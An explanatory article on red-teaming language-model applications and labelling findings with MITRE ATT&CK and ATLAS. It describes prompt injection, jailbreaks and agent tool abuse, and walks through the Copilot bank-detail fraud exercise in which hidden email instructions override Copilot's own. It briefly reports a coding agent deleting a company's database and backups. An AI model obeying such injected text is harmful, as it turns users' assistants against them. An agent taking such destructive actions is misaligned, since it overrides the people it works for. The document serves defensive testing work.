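# How threat-emulation firms test language models and map the findings to MITRE-style adversary frameworks

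## Threat emulation, adversary frameworks and prompt injection

In threat emulation, security testers reproduce the known behaviour of a real attacker, such as a criminal group or a state's hacking unit, against an organisation's systems and record which steps the defenders noticed. The practice developed around ordinary networks of servers and laptops. Offensive security firms, which companies hire to attack their systems, now also offer it for software built on large language models, including assistants that read a user's mail, chatbots that answer customers, and agents. An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line.

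Testers need a vocabulary for what they did, and much of it comes from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE publishes two catalogues of attacker behaviour. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS has the same form and covers attacks on AI systems. Many corporate security teams already plan, detect and report in ATT&CK's terms, so a finding about a chatbot that arrives with a label from one of the two catalogues fits into work they do anyway. (A finding is one recorded result of a test, with its evidence, severity and labels.)

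### Emulation before language models

ATT&CK began as an aid to emulation. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace it to a research programme that MITRE established in 2010 on a live part of its own network, where one team imitated intruders and another hunted for them in the logs. The attackers needed a list of behaviours to write scenarios, and the defenders needed the same list to measure progress. MITRE released the list to the public in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. For company networks alone, the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, along with 178 named attacker groups.

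Practitioners call the levels of the catalogue TTPs, short for tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given stage, a technique is the general method, and a procedure is the exact way the attacker carried it out. In an example from Strom and colleagues, the tactic is to obtain credentials. The technique is to dump them from the operating system, and a sub-technique is to read them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure would be the Russian group APT28 using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into that process and scrape its memory. This one procedure falls under three entries in the catalogue (PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory).

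An emulation engagement starts from these records. Pennington, Applebaum and colleagues (2021), in *Getting Started with ATT&CK*, break it into five steps:

1. Choose an attacker who plausibly threatens the organisation, and gather what the organisation and public reports know about them.
2. Translate that intelligence into ATT&CK techniques.
3. Arrange the techniques in the order in which the attacker would use them.
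4. Find or build tools that perform each technique the way the attacker does.
5. Run the operation, and work with the defenders to find out which steps they could not see, and why.

Suppose a company's intelligence staff worry about OilRig, an Iranian group. The testers compare the techniques in public reports about OilRig with those their usual toolkit can perform, and begin with the overlap. This corrects for the testers' habit of using their favourite methods, because a network that withstands those may still be vulnerable to OilRig's.

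The detection half of the exercise is easiest to see in a test of one technique. APT3, a Chinese group, has looked for shared folders on its victims' networks, which ATT&CK lists as Network Share Discovery. A tester runs one command that does the same and waits for the defenders' alert. In the example of Pennington and colleagues, no alert appears because the machine was not exporting its logs correctly. The defenders fix the export and run the test again. The test has helped the company improve its defences without finding a software vulnerability.

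Emulators copy their attackers less closely than the word "emulation" suggests. When MITRE wrote its model plan for APT3, it wanted testers to keep to the group's known TTPs, with some latitude in implementation. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* also acknowledges that public threat reports cover malware and first entry in detail but contain little on how attackers chain techniques together, so MITRE's staff supplied a sample sequence based on their general experience of red teaming. Alongside full plans, which run from first access to the attacker's objective, the public *Adversary Emulation Library* offers "micro" plans for short behaviours that several attackers share. For beginners, the slides of *Maturing Threat Informed Adversary Emulation with ATT&CK*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), mark the choice of a group as optional.

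### Emulation, simulation, penetration testing and red teaming

Attack simulation does not require a known attacker. Testers use attacks that are plausible for the target, whether or not anyone has carried them out. Strom and colleagues reserve "red teaming" for a similar exercise in which testers adopt an adversary's mindset without using known threat intelligence and try to reach an objective unnoticed. Others in security, such as Pennington and colleagues, use "red teaming" for all of these exercises, including emulation.

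Penetration testers check whether weaknesses in an agreed set of systems let an intruder in, and how far the intruder can get. They may use any method the contract allows, and whether the defenders notice is often secondary. A break-in can therefore count as a success in a penetration test but be of little use as threat emulation if no attacker of concern works that way.

When AI developers say they have red-teamed a model, they mean that testers tried to make it produce output it should withhold, such as weapons instructions or private data from its training set. Such a test may involve no network, no stealth and no defenders trying to detect the attack. AI red-teaming and security red-teaming have started to merge. In July 2026 MITRE added an entry called "AI Red Team" to the countermeasures in its AI catalogue, recommending an exercise that covers the complete system, including permissions,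 retrieval, ordinary software and the people who work with it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) advises testers to choose attacks from its own list of techniques, document both successful and failed attacks, and turn confirmed system failures into detection logic where that makes sense. This process is close to the emulation cycle above, applied to a system built around a model.

### The structure of ATLAS

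*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) justifies a separate catalogue for AI on the grounds that traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The July 2026 data support both points. Of the 16 tactics in ATLAS, 14 are linked to an ATT&CK tactic of the same kind, such as Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Persistence or Exfiltration. The newest, Lateral Movement, dates from October 2025. One match is now less exact, because ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in two in April 2026 and ATLAS still has it as one. The remaining two ATLAS tactics have no ATT&CK counterpart. AI Model Access covers the ways of reaching a model, from sending it queries through a product to full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation aimed at a particular model, such as training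 a stand-in to practise on or poisoning the target.

Techniques sit below tactics and have identifiers made up of "AML.T" and four digits. Sub-techniques add three more digits. Each technique or sub-technique has a description, the kinds of system it applies to (predictive, generative or agentic AI, or ordinary enterprise systems) and a grade of evidence. Some techniques also link to ATT&CK. For example, phishing is AML.T0052 in ATLAS and links to T1566 in ATT&CK, but prompt injection (AML.T0051) has no ATT&CK link.

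ATLAS also holds two types of case study, exercises and incidents. Exercises are demonstrations by researchers. In one, a team at Palo Alto Networks altered malicious web traffic until a detection model built to resemble the company's own product no longer recognised it. Incidents are events that real attackers caused. In another case study, someone generated mutant copies of a ransomware program and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service where security firms share malware samples. VirusTotal classified even the copies that could not run as members of the same ransomware family.

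MITRE grades the evidence for each technique along similar lines. It added this grade, called "technique maturity", to the data in September 2025, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three values. A technique is *feasible* if it has worked in a research or academic setting, *demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, and *realized* if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that lets users sort the matrix by these grades to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

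The grade reflects evidence that a technique has been used, not how often it works or how much damage it does. It can also lag behind MITRE's own text. Deepfake-assisted phishing, added to ATLAS in April 2026, is graded "feasible", the lowest of the three grades, although its entry lists real campaigns and cites a report of a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup.

Readers of older reports should also check which version of ATLAS was used. Cunningham and Dotter say that ATLAS is now released monthly, and entries are sometimes renamed. AI Agent Tool Invocation, for example, was called LLM Plugin Compromise until September 2025.

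### Prompt injection as an ATLAS entry

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The table lists its entry in the July 2026 data, along with three related entries that come up in the same attacks.

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection | Supplies text that displaces the model's original instructions | Realized |
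| AML.T0051.000 Direct | Types the text as a user of the model | Realized |
| AML.T0051.001 Indirect | Places the text in material that the model will read | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0051.002 Triggered | Plants text that a user's action or a system event sets off | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | Uses the agent's tools through the agent | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0054 LLM Jailbreak | Gets the model past its safety rules | Realized |
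| AML.T0056 Extract LLM System Prompt | Obtains the developer's standing instructions to the model | Feasible |

In the first three rows, the general entry and direct injection have the highest grade, while indirect injection is one grade lower. A finding labelled only with the general AML.T0051 therefore looks like something attackers have already done in the wild, even if the testers used indirect injection, for which MITRE claims only demonstrations. On MITRE's evidence, testers of indirect injection also have no real attacker to copy, so their tests are strictly attack simulation, whatever a firm calls them.

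### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

A language model works on one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Before each reply, the application assembles that sequence from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and perhaps some emails or a web page it has fetched. The model then computes a likely continuation. Developers mark where each part begins and ends, and they train models to give the system prompt precedence. But the marks are also tokens, and the precedence is learned in training, with no separate mechanism to enforce it. If a sentence in a fetched email reads like an instruction, the model may respond as though the user had given it.

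Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a carelessly written program passes them on as part of its own query. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's values separately, so that the database never reads the values as commands. Language models have no such second channel, because they take in both instructions and material as text to continue. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, identifies the same weakness in a report that Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* summarises. The Center adds that targeted training makes models handle these attacks better, but that studies indicate training alone is not enough.

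In direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the application. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves them in text the model will read later, such as a web page, a shared document or an email, without using the application. The victim is the person using it, who may have asked only for a summary. That person may be unable to see the text, for example because it is white on a white page, but the model still receives the characters.

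A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. MITRE's definition is wider and includes tampering with the model's weights, which an attacker can do if the model is openly published. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and one prompt can be both, but different defences stop them. In a prompt injection, hidden text in an email might make an assistant forward the latest invoice to an outside address. Forwarding invoices is a normal task that no safety rule forbids, and it is harmful here because of who gave the order. In a jailbreak, a user might get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent by presenting the request as fiction. That request is itself forbidden, and no third party is involved. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics therefore helps prevent the jailbreak but does hardly anything to stop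 the assistant from forwarding the invoice.

### From a bad answer to an action

A prompt injection against a chatbot without retrieval or tools produces bad text on the screen of the person who typed it. Retrieval and tools increase the risk. In retrieval, the application searches a store of documents and copies the best matches into the model's input, so anyone who can add a document to the store may get text into that input. When the model has tools, the application executes parts of its output as commands, such as sending an email, opening a page or running code. An attacker who controls that output can briefly use whatever permissions the application has. MITRE's entry on tool invocation notes that agents may have tools their users cannot reach directly, so the attacker can end up with more access than the victim has.

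Help Net Security reports on several demonstrations. In one, a coding assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions, collected pieces of the programmer's code and data on the keys to a cloud account, and sent them to an outside address. The tool's default settings allowed traffic to that address. In another, a research worm called Morris II arrived as malicious text in an email, and an AI email assistant stored the text in its retrieval database. The assistant later wrote new emails that included the text and some sensitive information, which spread the worm.

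Each of these is an abuse chain, a series of steps from the attacker's first input to harm, where each step enables the next. The older frameworks remain useful for AI systems because of these chains. MITRE's tool-invocation entry covers models that an organisation has connected to a command interpreter, and an attacker who reaches the interpreter can go on to use the techniques ATT&CK lists. SC Media, in a comparison of penetration testing with AI red teaming, claims that the usual progression of an intrusion does not carry over because a model has no equivalent of "shell access", meaning a command line on the victim's machine. This is true of a model with no tools, but not of many agents.

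### Why one attempt is not a test

SC Media's point about repetition is better supported. A command that lists shared folders returns the same result each time unless someone changes the machine, but a language model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed five minutes later.

If an injection works in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries it once will miss it nine times in ten. If *p* is the success rate and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 attempts that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and it takes 29 attempts to bring the chance of a miss below 5%. If the injection works only 1% of the time, 20 attempts miss it in 82% of cases, and it takes 299 to bring the chance of a miss below 5%. Attackers can make many more attempts than this, and one who sends the 1% injection to a thousand mailboxes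 can expect around ten successes.

Assuming that the runs are independent is optimistic. If the application's settings make the model answer almost identically each time, the tester learns little more from twenty runs than from one. The success rate also applies only to a particular wording and a particular version of the model and its filters, and a supplier can change either overnight. Attacks that chain several steps succeed less often. If three independent steps each work half the time, the full chain works in one run out of eight. A single reply may not repeat, but testers can reproduce a success rate over enough runs, so SC Media goes too far in concluding that reproducible exploits are impossible here. Testers report this rate as the attack success rate, the share of attempts they counted as successful, and they need to state their criteria for success as carefully as the number.

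The same arithmetic applies to testing detection during an emulation. An alert on stolen data can be tested only in runs where the attack reaches the data. At a 10% success rate, only two of twenty runs would get that far on average, which is too few to tell whether the alert is reliable.

### A list of weaknesses: the OWASP Top 10

Reports on language-model applications also refer to the Top 10 for LLM Applications, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Its third version came out on August 4, 2026. The list ranks weaknesses in software for the people who build it and is not designed to describe attacker behaviour, so it does not compete with ATLAS. ATT&CK, similarly, is not designed to be an inventory of ways to attack software, and Strom and colleagues refer readers to other MITRE catalogues for that.

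According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the new version ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency third, up from sixth. Excessive agency means that developers have given the model more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. This weakness exists before any attack, and an attacker exploits it through ATLAS's tool-invocation technique. Misinformation, ranked seventh, can occur without an attacker.

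OWASP's ranking relies heavily on practitioners' judgement. OWASP says prompt injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone, and attributes the low count to the effort teams put into fighting it. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found easier ways in. Either way, OWASP's main advice is that developers should assume the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and limit in advance what the model may do and where its output can go.

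## What consulting firms offer, and how one report combines two frameworks

Companies that want to test their AI systems against attack usually hire a security consultancy. Three American firms, CrowdStrike, Praetorian and TrustedSec, publish short sales documents that describe their AI testing services but include very little about how well the tests work.

### Three firms' accounts of their services

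The most detailed source is Praetorian's *AI Red Teaming*, a brochure for three services of increasing size. The GenAI Penetration Test, quoted at 2–4 weeks, follows the OWASP Top 10 and suits companies that have begun to build language models into their applications. GenAI Attack Path Mapping (4–8 weeks) follows MITRE ATLAS, and its testers look for vulnerabilities that attackers could chain together to cause serious harm. In the GenAI Red Team Operation (8–12 weeks), testers try to avoid detection while targeting the client's most sensitive AI assets, including models and research data on the underlying machines. Praetorian's methods include indirect prompt injection, poisoning of retrieval databases and model theft.

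Every Praetorian client receives an executive summary, a list of vulnerabilities with severity ratings, instructions for reproducing them, and recommendations. Attack Path Mapping adds a diagram of the attack chain. The Red Team Operation adds a narrative of the whole attack and an optional purple team exercise, in which attackers and defenders work together to improve the client's alerts.

CrowdStrike's *AI Red Team Services* describes a similar range, but names neither MITRE catalogue. CrowdStrike's penetration testers check language-model applications against the OWASP list. In its "adversary emulation exercises", the red team builds scenarios around the client's own uses of AI. CrowdStrike doesn't mention a specific attacker whose behaviour it would copy, so this may be closer to attack simulation. In a third service, the red team attacks while a blue team of defenders detects and responds.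 In July 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 additions to its own taxonomy of prompt injection techniques, which it calls the largest in the industry. ATLAS divides prompt injection into only three sub-techniques.

TrustedSec names no framework in *AI Cybersecurity Consulting*. The firm promises not to "apply a generic framework and call it done", and says it fits each job to the client's risks, technology and maturity. It offers a structured assessment of AI systems and their integrations, offensive testing, governance advice, and help after a breach. Its testers use prompt injection, model manipulation, attempts to extract data, and simulated abuse.

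None of the three descriptions includes client results, attack success rates or a sample finding. Praetorian says that ATLAS guides one of its services, but doesn't say how a tester chooses a label or whether a second tester checks it. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold client results, but it hardly explains why a firm would not publish its labelling method.

### The course of an engagement

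No single document describes a whole engagement, so this account combines the firms' own descriptions, ordinary penetration-testing practice and Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a 46-page report that the French security firm published in July 2026. The example used here is a company whose assistant answers staff questions from a shared document store and can send email.

The testers first list the model and its version, the documents it can retrieve, the tools it can call, and the account each tool runs under. Intrinsec sorts deployments into four types: copilots that a software vendor hosts, self-hosted chat with retrieval, agents with tools, and pipelines in which a company trains or adapts its own models. The type limits what a client can fix. With a vendor's copilot, the client mainly controls settings and access to data, while the vendor controls the model.

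The next step is a threat model, which sets out who might attack and with what access. For the example assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who can email the staff or a supplier who can edit a shared folder. The client and the testers then agree on rules for which systems and data are off limits, what would stop the test, and who knows about it. An agent needs stricter rules than a chatbot because a successful injection can make it send real messages to real people. To limit this risk, testers can plant dummy records and use outside addresses they own.

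The testers record every attempt during the attacks, including the failures. They can use Intrinsec's logging advice for defenders as a list of evidence to collect. The list includes the request's identifier, the model version, the documents retrieved, the tools called and their parameters, and whether an authorisation check let each call through. Without the document identifiers, the testers cannot show that the planted document caused the assistant's behaviour.

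Praetorian rates severity with version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on factors such as what access an attacker needs and what damage follows. CVSS has no field for a success rate, so an injection that works once in a hundred attempts can get the same score as one that works every time. The finding should therefore give the rate beside the score. The framework labels identify the attacker's behaviour but don't indicate how serious it is.

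None of the three firms mentions a retest, though penetration testers commonly offer one after the client has made repairs. For a language model, repeating the attack once is not enough. If an injection worked in 10% of runs before the repair, ten failed attempts in a row after it prove little, because an unrepaired system would give the same result 35% of the time. The testers should also reword the attack, in case the client has only blocked the original wording.

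### Intrinsec's scenarios and their evidence

For its report, Intrinsec collected 36 public cases, classed 16 as research and 20 as real-world incidents, and sorted them into 12 threat scenarios. In an emulation exercise, this work would come at the start, when testers gather intelligence about attackers and translate it into techniques. The report does not describe tests on clients.

Four scenarios concern text that reaches the model or leaks from it: direct injection, indirect injection through retrieved content, poisoning of a knowledge base, and extraction of the system prompt. Three concern what the application lets the model do: excessive permissions, abuse of an agent's tools, and careless handling of the model's output. In another two, attackers use a company's models at its expense and query a model systematically to train a copy. The last three are familiar security failures around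 the model: leaky logs, compromised software packages, and flaws in web applications.

Intrinsec concludes that tool abuse and supply-chain attacks seem to be the most important current risks because it found the most cases of them, six each, compared with five of indirect injection. A difference of one case means little, and the counts depend on what researchers and journalists choose to publish.

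The split between research and incidents is also looser than it looks. At least five of the 20 "real-world incidents" involved no hostile attacker:

- A coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds while trying to fix a credential problem.
- Air.Security, a security firm, ran an experiment with a malicious agent add-on that reached about 26,000 agents.
- A bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations in 2023.
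- Another bug let Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise emails that their senders had labelled confidential.
- A researcher reportedly found the open database of a chat app, with some 300 million messages.

The first two are among the three incidents in the tool-abuse scenario. The third, a wave of malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw agent, is the only real attack in that scenario. The supply-chain scenario is better supported, since real attackers took part in all four of its incidents.

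Two incidents are of particular interest to emulators because, in MITRE's July data, only researchers had demonstrated indirect injection. Microsoft found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a prefilled prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. The security firm SentinelOne found Mac malware containing fake system messages. If an analyst asks a language model to examine the malware, these messages may lead the model to report that the analysis session has broken down, and the analyst may give up. Testers can copy both techniques, but the attackers did not use injection in either case to steal a company's documents, the kind of damage Intrinsec lists first for this scenario.

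Intrinsec also warns that researchers can rarely attribute AI-specific techniques to a named attacker with high confidence. Two of the groups it names, the North Korean state group Sapphire Sleet and the criminal group TeamPCP, put malicious code into software packages that AI developers install, a method ATT&CK has described for years. A firm emulating a known group will therefore take most of its plan from ATT&CK and will have to simulate most of the AI-specific steps.

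### One attack path, labelled step by step

Intrinsec labels AI-native techniques with ATLAS and the rest of the intrusion with ATT&CK. In its four-step scenario for indirect injection, an attacker gains the ability to add or change content that the assistant searches, then plants instructions there. An employee's question retrieves the planted content, and the model follows the instructions, leaking data or using a tool.

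Intrinsec applies its labels to the scenario as a whole, but the table assigns them to individual steps in one version of the path, where the attacker starts with phishing and the assistant can send email.

| Step | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password | – | T1566 Phishing |
| The attacker logs in as that employee | – | T1078 Valid Accounts |
| The attacker saves a document with hidden instructions in the shared store | – | – |
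| A colleague's question retrieves the document, and the model follows the instructions | AML.T0051.001 Indirect | – |
| The assistant searches company files for confidential data | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | T1213 Data from Information Repositories |
| The assistant emails the data to the attacker | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | T1567 Exfiltration Over Web Service |

The rule works well for the first two steps, which any intruder might take, and for the injection itself. In the last two steps, the model does something that intruders have always done. Each of these steps gets a label from both catalogues, because the ATLAS label records the means (the attacker acted through an agent's tool) and the ATT&CK label records the purpose.

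The third step has no label because of how Intrinsec divides its scenarios. The injection scenario includes AML.T0093 (Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application), but that label fits an attacker who sends text through a public mailbox or support form, and here the attacker used a stolen account. Intrinsec's separate scenario for knowledge-base poisoning has labels for this act, AML.T0070 (RAG Poisoning) and T1565 (Data Manipulation), so a tester who consulted only the injection scenario would leave the step blank.

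The fourth step could also be mapped to MITRE's *Triggered* sub-technique, AML.T0051.002, which covers injections set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment. A colleague's question is a user's action, so testers could reasonably disagree about whether this injection is indirect, triggered or both.

The bracketed conditions in Intrinsec's lists also appear to be one line too high. For example, tool invocation is listed as applying only if the attacker planted the text through a public-facing application, a condition that makes sense for the next entry, AML.T0093. The list for tool abuse has the same error, with "destructive actions" beside an exfiltration technique.

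### Where the border gives way

Two of Intrinsec's own cases show that its rule leaves room for interpretation. In one, researchers put instructions in the title of a GitHub issue, and an AI agent that sorted issues ran commands that exposed the keys for publishing the software. In the other, researchers sent a false error report to Sentry, a service that collects software errors, and coding agents that investigated the error ran the attackers' package. In both attacks, an outsider's text in a bug tracker leads a coding agent to run code. Intrinsec gives the first the primary label of indirect injection, with tool invocation as a related technique, and reverses the two labels for the second. A client who counted only primary labels would therefore put the attacks in different categories.

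ATT&CK labels for exfiltration also vary. Intrinsec describes three attacks in which an assistant's answer makes the user's application load an external resource, such as an image or a font, and the request carries stolen data out. It labels an attack on Google Gemini T1567 (Exfiltration Over Web Service) and one on Microsoft 365 Copilot T1041 (Exfiltration Over C2 Channel), but gives no ATT&CK label for an earlier attack on Copilot. All three share the ATLAS label AML.T0077 (LLM Response Rendering), so ATLAS, the newer catalogue, is more consistent here.

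The deleted database case is more clearly mislabelled. Intrinsec lists AML.T0101 (Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation) for that scenario but tags the case with AML.T0085 (Data from AI Services), a technique for collecting data. The ATT&CK label, T1485 (Data Destruction), does describe what happened, although both catalogues exist to describe attackers and this case had no attacker.

The catalogues also overlap. ATLAS has its own entries for some ordinary techniques because attacks on AI systems use them. Intrinsec mapped the theft of ChatGPT session tokens through malicious browser extensions to both AML.T0012 in ATLAS and T1078 in ATT&CK, which share the name Valid Accounts.

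MITRE links some of these pairs in the data files behind ATLAS, where an entry may have an "attack-reference" field with the identifier and web address of its ATT&CK counterpart. In the July 2026 data, for example, the ATLAS tactic Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002) points to TA0043 in ATT&CK. A program can follow the field and put findings from both catalogues in one column. Prompt injection had no such field in that data, so a tester who wanted an ATT&CK label for the injection itself had no obvious candidate. Intrinsec explains that direct injection often amounts to a policy breach rather than a distinct step in an ATT&CK intrusion.

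### What changed in ATT&CK in 2026

Two releases in 2026 moved the border between the two frameworks by changing ATT&CK. In version 19, released on April 28, MITRE replaced the tactic Defense Evasion with two new ones, Stealth and Defense Impairment. The old tactic had grown to more than 40 techniques with no common aim, according to the Italian trade outlet Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19*. Some were ways to hide from working security tools, and others were ways to break the tools. The two need different responses because defenders find a hidden attacker by looking for unusual behaviour, but a disabled tool may leave them with nothing to examine.

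White text on a white page, aimed at a language model, would come under ATT&CK's Stealth tactic, which now includes Hide Artifacts (T1564). An injection that made an agent switch off a security program would come under Defense Impairment.

Some identifiers changed along with the names. SCYTHE, which sells emulation software, notes that Stealth kept Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. An older report that cites TA0005 for a disabled security tool now appears to describe hiding. SCYTHE advises security teams to update any detection rule or purple team exercise that refers to Defense Evasion. Some technique identifiers changed too, such as Disable or Modify Tools, which went from T1562.001 to T1685. Intrinsec gives no version for its ATT&CK labels and calls the technique identifiers stable, although some changed in April.

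Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE released on October 13, added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for company networks. In an AI-enabled attack, the intruder uses AI as a tool. ATT&CK already had entries for that, such as Query Public AI Services (T1682). In an AI-focused attack, the AI system is the target. Such attacks had been covered mainly by ATLAS. Version 20 also added a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

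Two of the new techniques are Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), both under the tactic Execution. Their names and numbers come from Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study site for security exams whose totals for the release match MITRE's. Prompt injection got its own entries in October, but ATT&CK had already mentioned it. A passage from version 19, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives it as an example of what attackers can hide in emails and documents with invisible characters.

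The new ATT&CK entries do not exactly match those in ATLAS. ATLAS treats prompt injection as one technique with direct, indirect and triggered sub-techniques, whereas ATT&CK has separate techniques for direct and indirect injection and none called triggered. A test that used both direct and indirect injection therefore covers one technique in ATLAS and two in ATT&CK. The scope may also differ. The *Direct* entry in ATLAS includes a user who misuses the model to generate harmful content, but ATT&CK's Execution tactic covers getting malicious code to run, and a chatbot that writes something offensive fits that poorly.

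### Comparing two reports

Testers can now label several steps from either catalogue.

| What the attacker does | ATLAS | ATT&CK v20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a phishing message | AML.T0052 | T1566 |
| Uses a stolen account | AML.T0012 | T1078 |
| Exploits a flaw in a public application | AML.T0049 | T1190 |
| Compromises a software supplier | AML.T0010 | T1195 |
| Types an injection into the model | AML.T0051.000 | T1699 |
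| Hides an injection in content the model reads | AML.T0051.001 | T1698 |

Suppose a company commissions a test from one firm in August and from another in late October, and both firms succeed with the attack path above. The first follows Intrinsec's rule and reports T1566, T1078, AML.T0051.001, AML.T0053, T1213 and T1567. The second uses only ATT&CK v20 and reports T1566, T1078, T1698, T1213 and T1567. Together the reports contain seven different labels, four of which appear in both. If the company's dashboard reads only ATT&CK identifiers, prompt injection first appears there in October and looks like a new weakness, even though the August test also found it.

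If the first firm had used ATLAS wherever it could, the overlap would be even smaller. MITRE's links could restore the match for phishing, but the July data contain no link from AML.T0051.001 to T1698, so someone would have to match the injections by hand.

Version changes complicate comparisons even between reports that use the same catalogue. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Sync* project provides tools and a method for moving work from one release of ATT&CK to the next, because most projects depend on a single release and MITRE publishes two a year. A client can use it to update a technique number that changed in April, but not to determine whether a tester who wrote "indirect injection" in August would have written T1698 in October.

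A client can prevent much of this in the contract by asking each firm to state the version of every catalogue it uses, label each step separately, and describe each step in plain words beside its label. A description such as "A colleague's question retrieved the planted document, and the assistant emailed three files to an outside address" means the same in August and October, even if the testers give it different codes.

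## Two email attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, mapped step by step

Intrinsec labels whole scenarios, whereas MITRE, in its ATLAS case studies, gives every step of an attack its own tactic and technique, with a short note on what the attacker did. Two of these cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their own email, files and messages. In each case, an outsider with no account at the company sends an employee one email, and Copilot reads it later while answering a question. One attack ends with a payment to the wrong bank account and the other with stolen data. Researchers carried out both, so MITRE classes them as exercises.

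### A payment to the wrong account

Zenity, a firm that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated the payment fraud in August 2024. In MITRE's record of the exercise (AML.CS0026), an employee who needs to pay a supplier asks Copilot for the supplier's bank details. Copilot answers with the attacker's account and adds a reference that makes the answer look trustworthy.

The researchers had noticed that Copilot indexed every email in an inbox, including unopened ones, so anyone who knew an employee's address could add text to the store that Copilot searches. Copilot still had to retrieve the attacker's email from a full mailbox and use it instead of the supplier's genuine records. To help Copilot retrieve the email, the researchers wrote a passage close to the question an employee would ask, with false bank details as the answer. To make Copilot use it, they added instructions for Copilot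 that they had worked out by trial and error on a separate instance.

MITRE divides the exercise into 14 steps (its own numbering starts at S00).

| Step | Tactic | Technique | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | AML.T0064 | Learn that Copilot indexes all incoming email |
| 2 | AI Model Access | AML.T0047 | Use Copilot to develop and carry out the attack |
| 3 | Discovery | AML.T0069.000 | Find the markers that separate the parts of Copilot's prompt |
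| 4 | Discovery | AML.T0069.001 | Find the internal names of Copilot's search function and of email items |
| 5 | Resource Development | AML.T0066 | Write content that a question about bank details will retrieve |
| 6 | Resource Development | AML.T0065 | Write instructions that override Copilot's own |
| 7 | Initial Access | AML.T0093 | Send the email |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | AML.T0068 | Hide the instructions from the recipient |
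| 9 | Persistence | AML.T0070 | Keep the false details in the index, ready for any matching search |
| 10 | Defense Evasion | AML.T0071 | Make the text look to Copilot like an extract from a real document |
| 11 | Execution | AML.T0051.001 | Get Copilot to follow the instructions |
| 12 | Privilege Escalation | AML.T0053 | Make Copilot's search use only the attacker's email |
| 13 | Defense Evasion | AML.T0067.000 | Control the reference that the employee sees |
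| 14 | Impact | AML.T0048.000 | Cause a financial loss if the employee pays |

MITRE also prints the email in six colours and matches them to seven of the steps. Green marks the separators that the researchers copied from Copilot's prompt (steps 3 and 10), and red marks the false bank details (step 9). Three others mark the sentence where the email switches from content to instructions (step 11), the order to ignore other sources (step 12) and the rules for citing the email (step 13). The last colour marks Copilot's internal names throughout the email (step 4).

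The other seven steps are either work the researchers did outside the text, such as finding out what Copilot indexes, or effects of the text. An analyst with only the email could recover about half of the labels. MITRE needed the researchers' account of their preparations for the rest, which is a good reason for testers to log their preparations as well as the attack.

MITRE's record does not include a success rate, and the financial loss is hypothetical. Microsoft said at the time that it was investigating and continuously improving its protections. The record does not include a fix.

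### Choosing a label for a passage

The citation rules in step 13 show how a tester maps a piece of text to a label. The attacker's goal is to keep the employee from doubting the answer, which MITRE puts under Defense Evasion. The general method is to manipulate the parts of a reply that people tend to trust, and ATLAS has a technique for this (AML.T0067) with a sub-technique for citations. MITRE lists three variants of the sub-technique: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation of material that the attacker supplied. The researchers used the third. Copilot's reference pointed to the email it had used, so an accuracy check would have found nothing wrong with the citation. The specific procedure was to instruct Copilot, in the email, to cite only that email and to use its usual citation format.

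The same characters can also need two labels. The researchers were doing Discovery when they probed Copilot to find its separators, and Defense Evasion, under False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071), when they put those separators in the email so that Copilot would wrongly treat part of it as a retrieved document. A program that assigned labels by matching text would miss this difference.

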